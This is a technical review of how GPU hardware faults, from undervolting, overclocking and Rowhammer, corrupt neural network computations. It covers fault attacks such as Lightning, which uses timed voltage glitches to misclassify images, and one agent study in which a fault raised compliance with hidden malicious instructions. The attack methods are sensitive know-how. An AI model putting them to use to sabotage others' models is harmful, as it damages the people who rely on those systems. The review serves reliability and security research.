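Faults in the control circuits, which assign work to the cores, had the most extreme outcomes. The chip often detected these faults, but when it did not, they frequently corrupted 20–75% of the output from one streaming multiprocessor, the block of cores that shares a scheduler. Faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted fewer values each, but these units fill most of the chip, so they have more places where a fault can occur.

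### Studies that assume one flipped bit

The one-bit model is a reasonable starting point for errors in stored data, but even there it does not always hold. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge. *GPUHammer* (2025) flipped eight bits this way on an Nvidia A6000, all of them single flips. *GPUThor* (2026) used a stronger version of the attack to cause double and triple flips within small blocks of memory on four Nvidia workstation cards. The cards' error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra stored bits to detect or repair memory errors, could not correct some of these.

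The bit-flip model can overstate or understate the effect of calculation errors. A study that flips a random bit in a 32-bit floating-point number changes the exponent a quarter of the time. Exponent errors were much rarer on the undervolted RTX 3090, so the study would overstate how often errors are huge. But it would also change only one number in a layer, whereas a real fault can corrupt many.

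The wrong numbers also follow patterns. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and threads in a warp share circuits. In the simulation by Tung and colleagues, corrupted values often appeared at regular intervals within each warp, such as every fourth or sixteenth position. Researchers who treat each number's error as independent would miss this.

Fault-injection software commonly offers only single-bit flips or flips of two adjacent bits. *Lightning* also assumed one-bit errors in its attack on image classifiers. *Probing Weaknesses in GPU Reliability Assessment* criticizes software-only methods more broadly for often neglecting hardware details. These methods' results diverged from those of an evaluation that followed faults from the hardware up through the software, and could lead designers to protect the wrong things.

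Tung and colleagues propose a replacement that still runs in ordinary software. It divides a layer's output into blocks that match the warps. For each affected value, it randomly picks an outcome (zero, NaN, infinity or ordinary bit flips) according to the frequencies from the simulation. If the outcome is bit flips, it also picks how many bits flip and which ones. To model a voltage attack properly, researchers would have to measure those frequencies on a card at an unsafe voltage, and they would probably differ between the memory path and the arithmetic units. Until then, researchers can run the same network with single flips, small mantissa errors, inverted bytes and zeroed blocks, and check whether their conclusion holds for all of them.

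## How a wrong number changes a network's output

How much an error matters to a neural network depends largely on how far the wrong number is from the right one, and that depends on which bits changed. For example, 0.5 in the 32-bit format is 3F 00 00 00 in hexadecimal. The top byte holds the sign and seven of the eight exponent bits. The second byte holds the last exponent bit and the first seven mantissa bits, and the lower two bytes hold the rest of the mantissa.

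| Error | New bytes | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit flipped | 3F 00 00 01 | 0.50000006 |
| Lowest byte inverted | 3F 00 00 FF | 0.500015 |
| Third byte inverted | 3F 00 FF 00 | 0.504 |
| Second byte inverted | 3F FF 00 00 | 1.99 |
| Top byte inverted | C0 00 00 00 | −2.0 |
| Top exponent bit flipped | 7F 00 00 00 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Inverting the top byte of 0.5 also flips the top exponent bit, but the result is only −2.0 because the six exponent bits below it change from 1 to 0, which cancels nearly all of what the top bit adds. A whole-byte error like those on the overclocked card in Tel Aviv therefore changes 0.5 far less than flipping the top exponent bit alone. The error is larger for smaller numbers, because inverting a smaller exponent gives a larger one, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about −164.

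Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, a proposal for protecting GPU memory, work out how large each kind of error can get. A sign flip changes a number by twice its own size. A single mantissa flip changes it by at most half its size, and even flipping every mantissa bit changes it by less than its full size. Flipping exponent bit p, counting from zero at the bottom, multiplies or divides the number by

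2^(2^p)

Flipping an exponent bit changes a number by a factor that ranges from 2 for the lowest bit to 2¹²⁸ for the top one. A flip from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by this factor, while a flip from 1 to 0 divides it, which moves the number towards zero and keeps the error smaller than the number itself. Every number below 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and most weights are well below 2, so flipping that bit nearly always makes a weight enormous. If the number is between 1 and 2, the flip produces infinity or NaN.

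### Smaller number formats

Many networks run in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. FP16 has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. BF16 keeps the eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format but has only seven mantissa bits. E4M3, a common 8-bit floating-point format, has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. INT8 stores a whole number from −128 to 127 with no exponent, and the software multiplies that number by a shared scale. The table assumes a scale at which 127 stands for 1.0, so 64 stands for 0.5 (more exactly, 0.504).

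| Format | Lowest bit flipped | Top exponent bit flipped | Top byte inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.50000006 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | −2.0 |
| BF16 | 0.504 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | −2.0 |
| FP16 | 0.5005 | 32,768 | −7.0 |
| E4M3 | 0.5625 | 128 | −7.5 |
| INT8 | 0.512 | −0.504 (top bit) | −0.512 |

Even the mildest error is noticeable in the shorter formats. The worst error is smaller than in the 32-bit format, except in BF16, which has the same range.

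In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues at AMD (2026) measured how many low bits a network can do without. They took 16 models, including image classifiers, image generators and language models, and flipped the same bit in every number of a chosen layer's output. Although this is much harsher than an occasional fault, flipping any one of the lowest 15 mantissa bits in the 32-bit format, the lowest six in FP16 or the lowest four in BF16 reduced quality by less than 1%. Image generators were the most sensitive and set these limits, while many other models tolerated more. This is consistent with the result from the undervolted RTX 3090, which classified images about as accurately as before when nearly all its errors were in the mantissa.

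A format's range matters more once errors reach the exponent. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected errors into language models and found that models using quantised integers such as INT8 recovered best, followed by FP16, the 32-bit format and BF16. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) reports that 32-bit and FP16 networks fell to chance accuracy when about one weight bit in 100,000 was wrong, while networks with one-bit weights stayed usable with up to about one in 1,000 wrong.

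INT8 networks are also vulnerable, though their fixed range means an attacker typically needs more flips for the same effect, according to *TFL* (2026), a paper on bit-flip attacks. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials that flipped random INT8 weight bits in OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of three per 10,000. Most trials left the model close to normal. In 26 of them, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose above 100, and in the worst case it reached 6,442. The researchers traced some of these collapses to a single bit.

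### What a network absorbs

A layer's activations are the numbers it passes to the next layer. An error in one activation can affect the network's output only if it persists through every later layer, and several common operations can remove it.

ReLU is a simple and popular choice for the function f at the end of a layer. It replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If a fault turns a correct value of −0.3 into −2.0, ReLU still returns zero, but if the fault turns it into 10³⁸, ReLU passes the error on in full.

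Pooling has a similar bias. Max pooling, which image networks use to shrink a grid of activations, keeps only the largest value in each small patch. An error that makes a value too small disappears if another value in the patch was already the largest, but an error that makes a value huge always gets through. Average pooling divides the error by the number of values in the patch, which helps against an error of 2 but hardly at all against one of 10³⁸.

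Normalisation is more complicated. Layer normalisation, which most language models use in some form, rescales a list of n numbers so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. Suppose one of them is so large that the rest are negligible. After rescaling,

outlier ≈ √n, every other value ≈ −1/√n

Normalisation absorbs small errors well but handles extreme ones badly. If one of 4,096 numbers is extremely large, normalisation changes it to about 64 and the others to about −0.016. The outlier is no longer enormous, but the differences between the other 4,095 numbers, which carried the useful information, are almost gone.

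Language models also have residual connections, which add each layer's output to a running total instead of replacing it. An outlier stays in that total and reaches every later layer. Ko and colleagues think this is one reason language models did worse than an image classifier in their tests. The classifier, ResNet-50, kept its accuracy when one bit in a billion was wrong, whereas Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to chance at the same error rate. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the language model has hundreds of times as many weights, so the same error rate gives it many more wrong bits.

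An error that survives all the layers must still change the ranking of the final scores. Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, define the margin as the gap between the highest score and the second highest:

margin = top score − second score

Suppose a digit classifier gives "7" a score of 9.1 and "1" a score of 6.3, a margin of 2.8. One weight contributing to the score for "7" is 0.5, and it multiplies an activation of 1.5. If a fault inverts the weight's top byte, the weight becomes −2.0 and the score for "7" falls by 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75, to 5.35, so the network's output changes to "1". If the fault inverts the lowest byte instead, the score changes by about 0.00002 and the output stays the same. With a margin of 5, the output would have stayed "7" after either fault.

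Yayla and Kumar tested the idea by training networks to produce larger margins. With 1% of bits wrong, these networks were up to 15% more accurate than ones with standard training, although their training included no bit errors. This is fairly good evidence that the margin itself protects the answer from bit errors.

Where the error occurs also matters. *HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) injected errors into image classifiers and counted an answer as corrupted only if the top class changed. On average, 30% of the feature maps (the grids of activations that the network's filters produce) accounted for 76% of the corrupted answers.

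Extreme values probably cause most of the output errors. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) reports a test that flipped two to five random bits. Limiting activations to their normal range reduced the average share of corrupted outputs from 47.55% to 0.87% for two image classifiers, and from 58.38% to 6.97% for two driving networks that output a steering angle. More errors remained in the driving networks because a moderate error changes a steering angle directly but may leave a classifier's top class unchanged.

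### One input or every input

An error in an activation affects only one input, because the network computes new activations for the next one. An error in a stored weight affects every input whose computation uses that weight, until the software reloads the correct value from a clean copy.

Voltage faults in the arithmetic units mostly produce short-lived errors. An error lasts only if the wrong value overwrites something the GPU will use again. This could happen if the attack coincides with loading the weights into memory, or during training, when the GPU rewrites the weights at every step.

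*Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) simulated lasting errors by flipping every bit of every weight in eight small digit classifiers, one at a time. It counted a flip as harmful if the network lost more than a tenth of its accuracy. *GPUHammer* later caused such an error on a real GPU, using Rowhammer's repeated memory accesses rather than a change in voltage. The result shows what one wrong weight can do, but not that a voltage attack could produce one.

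The attacker in this experiment was an ordinary user who took turns with the victim on an Nvidia A6000 with its error-correcting memory turned off. The attacker found a memory cell that flipped reliably, then released that piece of memory so that the victim's program would store its weights there. The victim ran five standard image classifiers with FP16 weights, which sorted photographs into 1,000 classes.

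A single flipped bit cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. The researchers tried four flips. Two hit the top exponent bit, and each of these reduced the accuracy of all five networks to about 0.1% or less. The other two hit the mantissa and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.02 becomes about 1,311. A convolutional network applies the same weight at many positions in every image, so one wrong weight can corrupt many of the values it computes. With 1,000 classes, a network that gave the same answer every time would score 0.1% accuracy.

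These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per flip, each of which placed a different weight on the vulnerable cell. The average loss was already 20% of the original accuracy after two attempts and more than 99% after eight. The researchers could not repeat the attack on 32-bit weights because none of the flips they had found landed on the top exponent bit.

An attack like this makes the classifier useless but does not let the attacker choose its output. It is also easy to detect, since anyone who runs a few images with known labels through the network will see that something is wrong.

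### How an error spreads through generated text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores the possible tokens, picks one and adds it to the text, then uses the longer text as its next input. A wrong token therefore becomes part of the input for everything that follows. If a model working out a bill writes 38 instead of 36, the total will be wrong even if the GPU makes no further mistakes.

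An error can also reach the output through the key-value cache, where the model keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The error can enter the cache without changing the current token and still influence a later one.

Huang and colleagues followed both routes. They injected one bit flip per run, in software, into three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights and tested them on 13 tasks. The models always picked the token with the highest score, so an error had to overcome the margin to change the token, just as in an image classifier. Many deployed chatbots pick partly at random, so a small error can occasionally change which token they pick, although chance alone can also change it.

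For multiple-choice questions, only the first token of the answer counted. On one set of yes-or-no questions, an activation error while Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was generating that token reduced its accuracy from 84.0% to 79.4%. An activation error during a later token did not affect accuracy.

A lasting error did more harm than a temporary one on a programming test, which required longer answers. Without errors, the three models solved 42.4% of the problems on average. An activation error while the model read the question reduced this to 40.2%, and a weight error that lasted from that point on reduced it to 38.2%. Flipping a bit directly in the key-value cache lowered accuracy on a set of science questions by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points.

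The effect of an error depends on which token it hits. For one arithmetic problem, the researchers injected 100 errors at every fourth token between the 4th and the 64th. The answer stayed right nearly every time at most positions, but accuracy fell by up to 10% at two. They suspect the tokens at those two positions were numbers the later reasoning depended on. Errors in early tokens were also harder to recover from than errors in late ones.

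Errors in the early and middle layers usually faded, while errors in the last three or four layers reduced accuracy more because few layers remained to correct them.

When a language model acts as an agent, calling software tools and reading the results, an error can spread into its actions. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) ran more than 4,300 tasks with two bits flipped in one random weight, leaving the error in place for the whole task. With Qwen3.6-27B on one set of tasks, 11.3% of the runs ended with the agent repeating a single token until it hit its length limit, and none of these runs recovered. Badly formed tool calls were less serious, since the agent still completed the task in about a quarter of those cases, for instance by trying again after a call had no effect.

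Other runs looked normal but contained a wrong number or a misdirected message, which is harder to notice. One random fault also made the agent obey malicious instructions hidden in its data in 43% of cases instead of 31%, while it did its ordinary work equally well. The researchers chose to replay that fault because it had already made the agent obey such an instruction, so it is not typical. Across all the random faults, the average rate barely changed.

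### Flipping bits in a running language model

Most of these experiments alter a weight or an activation. Two 2026 studies of language models instead changed the values that individual GPU instructions read. Both injected the errors in software rather than by lowering the voltage, so they show how a model responds to a wrong number but not how often a low voltage would produce one.

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (January 2026), Chai, Liu and colleagues tested two sizes each of GPT2, Llama3.2 and Qwen3, with between 124 million and 3.2 billion weights, on an Nvidia A100. Their tool intercepted a randomly chosen instruction while the model ran and flipped one bit in a register that the instruction was about to use. They did this 4,000 times per model, with one to eight flips per run, and counted a run as abnormal if it crashed or if any token differed from the normal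 output.

With one flip, 21.7% of runs were abnormal on average. With eight flips, 85.6% were. That is almost exactly what you would expect if each flip acted independently:

1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 0.859

So the flips do not seem to make each other much worse. Each one is simply another chance to hit something important.

Many of the abnormal runs were crashes, often because the flip had corrupted a memory address. When the researchers flipped a chosen low bit (0 to 12), about 17% of runs crashed, but fewer than 1% finished with wrong text. The exception was the top exponent bit, which gave wrong text in 23.4% of runs for GPT2 and 24.2% for Llama3.2 when flipped. One such flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flipping the sign bit next to it did far less harm.

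The researchers also examined 200 runs that finished with wrong text. Wrong numbers in the calculation caused 89% of them. In the other 11%, the program used wrong but valid addresses, so it read or wrote the wrong data without crashing.

The output layer, which turns the last activations into token scores, was the most fragile part of every model. In the smaller Qwen3 model, more than 18% of the errors that altered this layer's output also altered the text. For the normalisation layers, the share was generally below 2%. This fits with errors fading as they pass through later layers, since no layers follow the output layer.

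The comparisons between tasks are less convincing. The models seemed most fragile when predicting or summarising long passages, and fairly robust on school mathematics problems. But injecting errors this way is so slow that the researchers used only one example or passage per task, and the ranking of tasks might have been different with other examples.

The share of crashes may be different in a voltage attack. The tool chose instructions at random, including those that calculate addresses, but a low voltage affects the slowest circuits first, and these may or may not calculate addresses.

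### Errors during training

During training, a brief calculation error can become a lasting error in the weights. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which computes gradients that show how to change each weight to improve those predictions. An optimiser uses the gradients to update the weights, so an error in a gradient carries over into the weights.

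For *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (April 2026), Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao trained Llama-type models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights on a single Nvidia L40S. Their tool flipped a bit in the input to a matrix-multiplication instruction and restored the original value straight afterwards, so only the result of the calculation was wrong.

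Training used BF16, and only bit flips in the exponent, not the mantissa or sign, noticeably changed the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Flips in the higher exponent bits often produced NaN.

Errors in the forward pass usually caused at most a short spike. Nearly all the measurable harm came from the backward pass, where some errors raised the overall size of the gradients from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹. A standard precaution called gradient clipping limits this. If the combined size of the gradients exceeds a threshold, it scales them all down:

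new gradient = gradient × threshold / combined size

Clipping prevented most of the severe damage, but it fails when the combined size of the gradients is infinite. The formula then multiplies every finite gradient by zero, so the model learns nothing from that batch of text, and the optimiser keeps moving the weights in the direction of earlier steps. In a run without clipping, one corrupted gradient stopped training entirely because it made the running average of past gradient sizes infinite. The optimiser divides each update by this average, so every update it affected was zero.

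How often the errors occurred made a large difference. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model normally had a loss of 4.30. The researchers repeated the training with one harmful type of backward-pass error at four rates:

| Steps with injected errors | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Longer runs of 10,000 steps had a fault injected about once every 100 steps, and each fault lasted one to five steps. The faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61 for the smallest model, from 3.25 to 3.37 for the middle one and from 3.26 to 3.34 for the largest. These increases correspond to losing 3,000 to 4,000 steps of training, or 30 to 40 steps per fault.

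The researchers chose these rates as a stress test, and they are higher than those large training projects report from ordinary hardware faults. An attacker could try to reach them, but would have to cause errors in the exponent, not just the mantissa, without crashing the card. The loss does not fully measure the damage, because in the tests of individual bits and kernels, every run with injected errors ended with different weights from the normal run, including those whose loss was unchanged.

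Large models train on many GPUs, which combine their gradients after each step, so one faulty GPU could spoil the update for all of them. Altenbernd and colleagues expect this to make the problem worse, but they did not test it.

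## Attacks on image classifiers through driver controls

Two research groups have used a GPU's own voltage and clock controls to make image classifiers give wrong answers. One is at Northeastern University in Boston, and the other is mainly at Tsinghua University and the Harbin Institute of Technology in China. Changing the voltage or clock disturbs the whole chip, so an attacker can't choose which numbers to corrupt, as a researcher can when flipping bits in software. The attack works only if the errors happen to affect something important.

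### The overdrive attacks

The Northeastern group first attacked encryption. In 2020, Majid Sabbagh, Yunsi Fei and David Kaeli introduced what they called an overdrive attack, which caused faults in AES encryption on an AMD GPU. As Wang and Oswald describe it, a program on the host CPU chooses a combination of voltage and frequency outside the card's specification and sends it to the GPU's control registers while a kernel is running, which causes random faults.

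Later that year, the group tried the attack on a neural network in *New Passive and Active Attacks on Deep Neural Networks in Medical Applications* (Gongye, Li and colleagues, 2020). They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, pneumonia and normal. The dataset had 6,354 images, including the test images. When they ran the overdrive attack during classification, the GPU silently produced wrong numbers, and they report a significant decrease in accuracy. An attacker can do harm here without controlling which wrong answer the classifier gives, because a missed infection can be fatal and a false alarm frightens the patient and takes up hospital resources.

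In 2021, the three researchers behind the original attack published a two-page paper, *Overdrive Fault Attacks on GPUs*, and a longer one, *GPU Overdrive Fault Attacks on Neural Networks*. According to the survey by Wang and Oswald, the original attack had imprecise timing, and the researchers had not analysed how the faults led to silent data corruption. In the longer paper, they addressed both problems and made a convolutional network misclassify its inputs. This description of the longer paper relies on the survey, which gives no figures for the timing or the loss of accuracy.

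Qiu and colleagues present *Lightning* as the first attack to get through the secure isolation of GPU clouds and attack a neural network with GPU hardware faults. Northeastern had already attacked a network with such faults a year earlier, in the X-ray experiment, so the claim to be first depends on getting through the cloud isolation, which Qiu and colleagues tested only in an imitation cloud.

### Random faults and directed faults

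*Lightning* begins with an unsuccessful attack. Qiu and colleagues first caused faults in an Nvidia GTX 1650 without controlling where or when they occurred, and the four classifiers they tested lost only 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points of accuracy. LeNet-5 and AlexNet classified handwritten digits from MNIST, ResNet-18 classified the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and MobileNet recognised people in the Yale face dataset, which has 165 greyscale photographs of 15 people. MobileNet lost the most accuracy, but its loss corresponds to about 11 photographs at most.

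Wang and Oswald give the usual explanation, that later layers absorb most random errors. Omidi and colleagues similarly found accuracy nearly unchanged on the undervolted RTX 3090. Boutros (2020), in *Neighbors From Hell*, also overclocked an FPGA neural network accelerator to 1.18–1.31 times its normal performance without affecting its accuracy, although the faster clock may simply have caused few errors.

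But random faults do harm if there are too many of them. In the X-ray experiment, the Northeastern group used the overdrive attack before improving its timing, and it still reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 significantly, whereas *Lightning*'s random faults lowered the accuracy of the same type of network by 3.5 points. The number of errors is an obvious possible reason for the difference, but Qiu and colleagues do not report how many errors each random run caused, and the two experiments also used different images and probably different cards.

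Qiu and colleagues concluded that an attacker has to direct the faults at the numbers that most affect the network's answer. *Lightning* does this in two stages. It first ranks the numbers inside the network by how sensitive the answer is to them, then searches for a disturbance that causes faults in the highest-ranked ones.

### How *Lightning* ranks the numbers

The ranking covers the network's activations. For each bit of each activation, the method flips the bit in software, runs the rest of the network and records how much the loss, or prediction error, rises. If it rises enough, the answer changes to another class. The score of an activation is the average over its bits:

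score = average of (loss with the bit flipped − loss without the flip)

The method targets the activations with the highest scores. It discards any activation whose average is negative, because flipping a bit in it tends to improve the answer. The hardware experiments used at most ten targets, because one inference is too short for many faults.

Qiu and colleagues call this a fast gradient method and compare it with a standard technique for making adversarial images, which can calculate the effect of changing every pixel in a single backward pass through the network. A bit flip is all or nothing, so *Lightning* has to try each one. The standard LeNet-5 has about 8,000 activations of 32 bits each, so a single image requires roughly 260,000 trial flips. An attacker could do this in advance on their own computer, but hardly in the moment before the victim's GPU processes the image.

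The ranking comes in two versions. The per-input version uses one image and its correct label. The per-model version sums the scores over all training images, so the attacker uses one list of targets for every image.

Before trying real faults, the researchers tested the ranking in a simulation on LeNet-5. Flipping the most harmful bits did more damage than flipping a random bit in each of the most sensitive activations. Choosing between the mantissa and the exponent also helped. They tried neither method on hardware because it is very hard to flip a particular bit by changing the voltage or clock. The hardware attack therefore targets entire values and treats every bit as equally likely to flip.

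This assumption affects which numbers come out on top. In the 32-bit format, an activation between 2 and 4 has five exponent bits that each multiply it by 16 or more when flipped. An activation between 0.5 and 1 has only one. The ranking therefore probably favours activations that are already large. If an attacker flips one random bit in each of ten activations, the probability of at least one such jump is

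between 2 and 4: 1 − (27/32)¹⁰ ≈ 0.82
between 0.5 and 1: 1 − (31/32)¹⁰ ≈ 0.27

So ten single-bit errors could plausibly ruin most answers if they are spread evenly over the bit positions and hit large activations. On the RTX 3090, however, nearly all the errors were in the mantissa. If the same was true of the cards in *Lightning*, the ranking would be a poor guide to which numbers to target. The paper does not break down its real faults by bit position, so it is hard to tell.

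### How the attack finds the right moment

The attacker's program runs on the CPU. It sets the CPU and GPU to safe, fixed speeds and clears leftover state, such as cached data, so that the network takes about the same time on every run. It then waits until the GPU should be working on a target, briefly applies an unsafe voltage or clock speed, and restores the safe settings. A disturbance that lasts too long can crash the card.

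To learn how long to wait, the attacker runs the network at a fixed speed and measures when it reaches each target. This gives only an estimate because the timing varies slightly between runs. The researchers therefore used a genetic algorithm, a kind of automated trial and error. It tries a set of candidate disturbances on the network, each with its own timing, length and strength. It then mixes and slightly changes the candidates, generally keeps the ones that reduce accuracy most, and repeats until the results are good enough or time runs out.

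### How much accuracy the networks lost

Directed faults did far more damage than random ones. These are the results for the GTX 1650:

| Network and images | No faults | Random faults | Directed, per input | Directed, per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 98.2% | 94.0% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| AlexNet, digits | 98.7% | 96.8% | 26.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-18, digits | 99.1% | not reported | 28.9% | 34.7% |
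| ResNet-18, colour photographs | 97.6% | 94.1% | 31.1% | 36.0% |
| MobileNet, faces | 98.8% | 92.0% | 26.1% | 35.8% |

The researchers repeated the directed attacks on a GTX 1050 and an MX230. Across all three GPUs, the average loss was 67.7 percentage points with targets chosen per input and 61.3 with targets chosen once per model. The paper's headline figure of 64.5 is the mean of these two averages. The individual per-input results average 68.0, so the 67.7 figure is slightly off. The largest reported loss, 78.3 points, is for LeNet-5 on the GTX 1650.

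Under per-input attacks, average accuracy was highest on the MX230, at about 37%, compared with 28% on the GTX 1050 and 26% on the GTX 1650. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the MX230's narrow range of voltages and frequencies. If they are right, limiting that range offers at least partial protection.

All the networks still did better than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time for the digits and photographs and about 7% for the faces.

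Knowing the image helped the attacker little. The per-model attack lets the attacker reuse one list of targets, and it was only 6.4 points less effective than the attack that used the image. This suggests that some parts of a network are sensitive for nearly every input. Another possible explanation is that the attack mainly hit a sensitive layer, and the exact numbers within that layer mattered less.

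### Making the network give a chosen answer

Qiu and colleagues also tried to make LeNet-5 mistake one digit for another of their choice. The paper's detailed results are for the GTX 1650, with a target digit chosen for each input. They made 100 attempts for each of the 90 possible pairs of true and target digits, and 67.9% of all attempts succeeded. The hardest digit to produce was 0, with a success rate of 56.7%, compared with an average of 69.2% for the others. They suggest this is because a handwritten 0 looks too different from the other digits.

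Adversarial images reach about 98%, according to the paper. An attacker making an adversarial image can adjust every pixel and try many times, while one using a fault attack has to act within one short calculation and has much less control over the errors.

Even so, 67.9% is surprisingly high. In the untargeted attack on the same card, LeNet-5 was wrong 80.1% of the time. If those wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other digits, each would come up about 9% of the time. Something must therefore be biasing the output towards the chosen digit.

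It is not clear how the attack made the network output a chosen digit. The published ranking favours bit flips that raise the loss for the correct answer, which pushes the network away from the right digit but not towards any particular wrong one. An attacker could instead look for flips that lower the loss for the chosen digit, but the paper does not describe doing this. The genetic algorithm might also have found disturbances that happen to produce a given digit, since a faulty network may give the same wrong answer for many images and the researchers could have searched separately for each digit.

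### How precisely a glitch can be aimed

The search varies the start and length of a disturbance in one-millisecond steps. The paper does not report the inference time, but a millisecond is long for a LeNet-5 inference.

A single step of the search could move the disturbance from before the inference to after it, because LeNet-5 might run in a fraction of a millisecond with efficient software. The network needs about 400,000 multiplications per image, and a GTX 1650 can do more than a trillion per second, so by a rough estimate the arithmetic could take less than a microsecond. In practice, most of the running time is spent launching kernels, at several microseconds each.

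Ten separate faults are even harder to fit into one inference. If the shortest disturbance lasts one millisecond, ten need at least ten milliseconds, plus time to restore the safe settings in between. The inferences in the experiment may have been slower than estimated here, since the software ran in a Linux environment on top of Windows, or the researchers may have processed many images at once. A single disturbance may also have caused several errors. Larger networks such as ResNet-18 take longer to run, so an attacker might at least be able to choose which group of layers to disturb.

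Even with perfect timing, an attacker could not target a single activation. The voltage and clock affect the whole GPU, and a GTX 1650 has 896 arithmetic cores working in parallel. LeNet-5's first layer has 4,704 activations, and the GPU computes many of them at once. An attacker can time the fault to hit a chosen layer, but which activation in it goes wrong depends on which circuits happen to be slowest. Qiu and colleagues partly acknowledge this, saying that the results on hardware were worse than in simulation mainly because the faults missed their intended time and position.

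The experiments are good evidence that a tuned disturbance does much more damage than an untuned one, but weak evidence that the ranking of numbers by sensitivity is the reason. The search selects for any disturbance that reduces accuracy, so it could find harmful ones without the ranking. It also adjusts the disturbance's strength, so the directed attacks may have caused more errors than the random ones. Qiu and colleagues could have tested these possibilities by running the same search without the ranking, or with the least sensitive numbers as targets, and counting the wrong bits each time.

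The targeted attack depends more on precise faults. A huge value in one of the last layers favours the classes that give it the most weight, so an attacker who could choose its position could influence the classification. But the shared voltage and the one-millisecond steps seem to rule out such control in a network as fast as LeNet-5, so the targeted result needs independent confirmation more than the others do.

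### What the attacker has to know

In *Lightning*'s threat model, a protected virtual machine prevents the attacker from accessing the victim's weights or network structure. But the ranking requires running the network hundreds of thousands of times with altered bits, and the search requires measuring its accuracy after each attempt. The attacker therefore needs the network itself or a close copy, preferably on the same model of GPU.

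Many services run networks that anyone can download, so a copy may be easy to get. If the network is private, the attacker would have to steal it first, which is sometimes possible. Gongye and colleagues recovered the weights of a small digit classifier on a CPU in less than an hour. They chose the inputs and timed the calculation, which worked because the processor was much slower at multiplications whose results were extremely close to zero. The recovered network matched the original's accuracy of 96.04%. Wang and Oswald also describe an attack that recovered the weights of a convolutional network's layers from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions, though this requires getting close to the card. *Lightning* did not include either kind of theft.

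The per-input attack also requires the attacker to know the image and its correct label before the victim's network processes it, and to have enough time to rank the activations. A secure cloud is supposed to hide the customer's data, so this seems unrealistic unless the attacker supplies the image. For instance, they might know which photograph a face recognition system is about to check. The per-model attack avoids this requirement, but it uses the training data, or at least similar images.

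The attacker also has to know when each inference starts. This is probably the easiest part, because the hypervisor still schedules work on the GPU.

### A cloud made of containers

Qiu and colleagues ran their experiments on three consumer GPUs in Windows computers, two of which had laptop processors, rather than in a cloud. They could not find an open-source version of the secure cloud designs they wanted to attack, and the ordinary virtual machine software they considered did not virtualise the GPU. They therefore ran Linux inside Windows and put each network in a container, which stood in for a customer's virtual machine. Containers separate programs but let them share an operating system kernel. The researchers also added a layer that encrypted all communication between the containers and the simulated hypervisor, modelled on a published design called CloudVisor.

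This setup is enough to show the basic point, because a low voltage affects the circuits in the same way whether the program runs in a container, a virtual machine or neither. Encryption and memory isolation control who can read or change data, but neither checks whether the GPU multiplied two numbers correctly.

The experiments do not show that the attack would work in a real cloud. Datacentre cards have different power systems and may not accept the same commands from the driver. A busy server may also process images in large batches or run several customers' jobs at once, which would make it harder to predict when the GPU reaches a given layer. The networks tested were also tiny by current standards. They sorted small images into 10 or 15 classes, and none was a language model.

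Wang and Oswald's survey gives some reason to take the threat model seriously. In many research designs for confidential computing on GPUs, the part of the driver that sets voltage and frequency is outside the protected area, so a malicious host would still control both settings. Qiu and colleagues propose moving that control out of the host's reach. In 2024, Wang and Oswald considered it too early to test such attacks in practice because protected GPUs were not yet widely available.

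### The journal version and later work

Qiu and colleagues published a journal version of *Lightning* in November 2023, with Rihui Sun as first author. They changed the title from one about striking the secure isolation on GPU clouds to one about attacking deep learning accelerators, and the new abstract does not mention clouds. These changes better describe what the experiments tested.

The journal version reports an average accuracy loss of 69.1 points in untargeted attacks, the figure that Wang and Oswald quote. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 64.5, which combines the per-input and per-model attacks. The journal version has the same 67.9% success rate for targeted attacks and the same numbers of GPUs and networks, so it is not an independent confirmation. In the 2021 paper, the researchers planned to attack training next.

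No one is known to have independently replicated *Lightning* or the Northeastern attacks on neural networks. The undervolting experiment on the RTX 3090 by Omidi and colleagues comes closest, but they did not try to time the faults, so it provides little evidence about directed faults.

Attacks on other hardware have progressed further. In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) used a single clock glitch to make a convolutional network on an FPGA give a wrong answer of their choice. They describe it as the first successful attack of this kind on an FPGA. The glitch hits the last step, argmax, which picks the highest score. No later layer can correct an error there, and the attacker does not need to find sensitive numbers elsewhere in the network.

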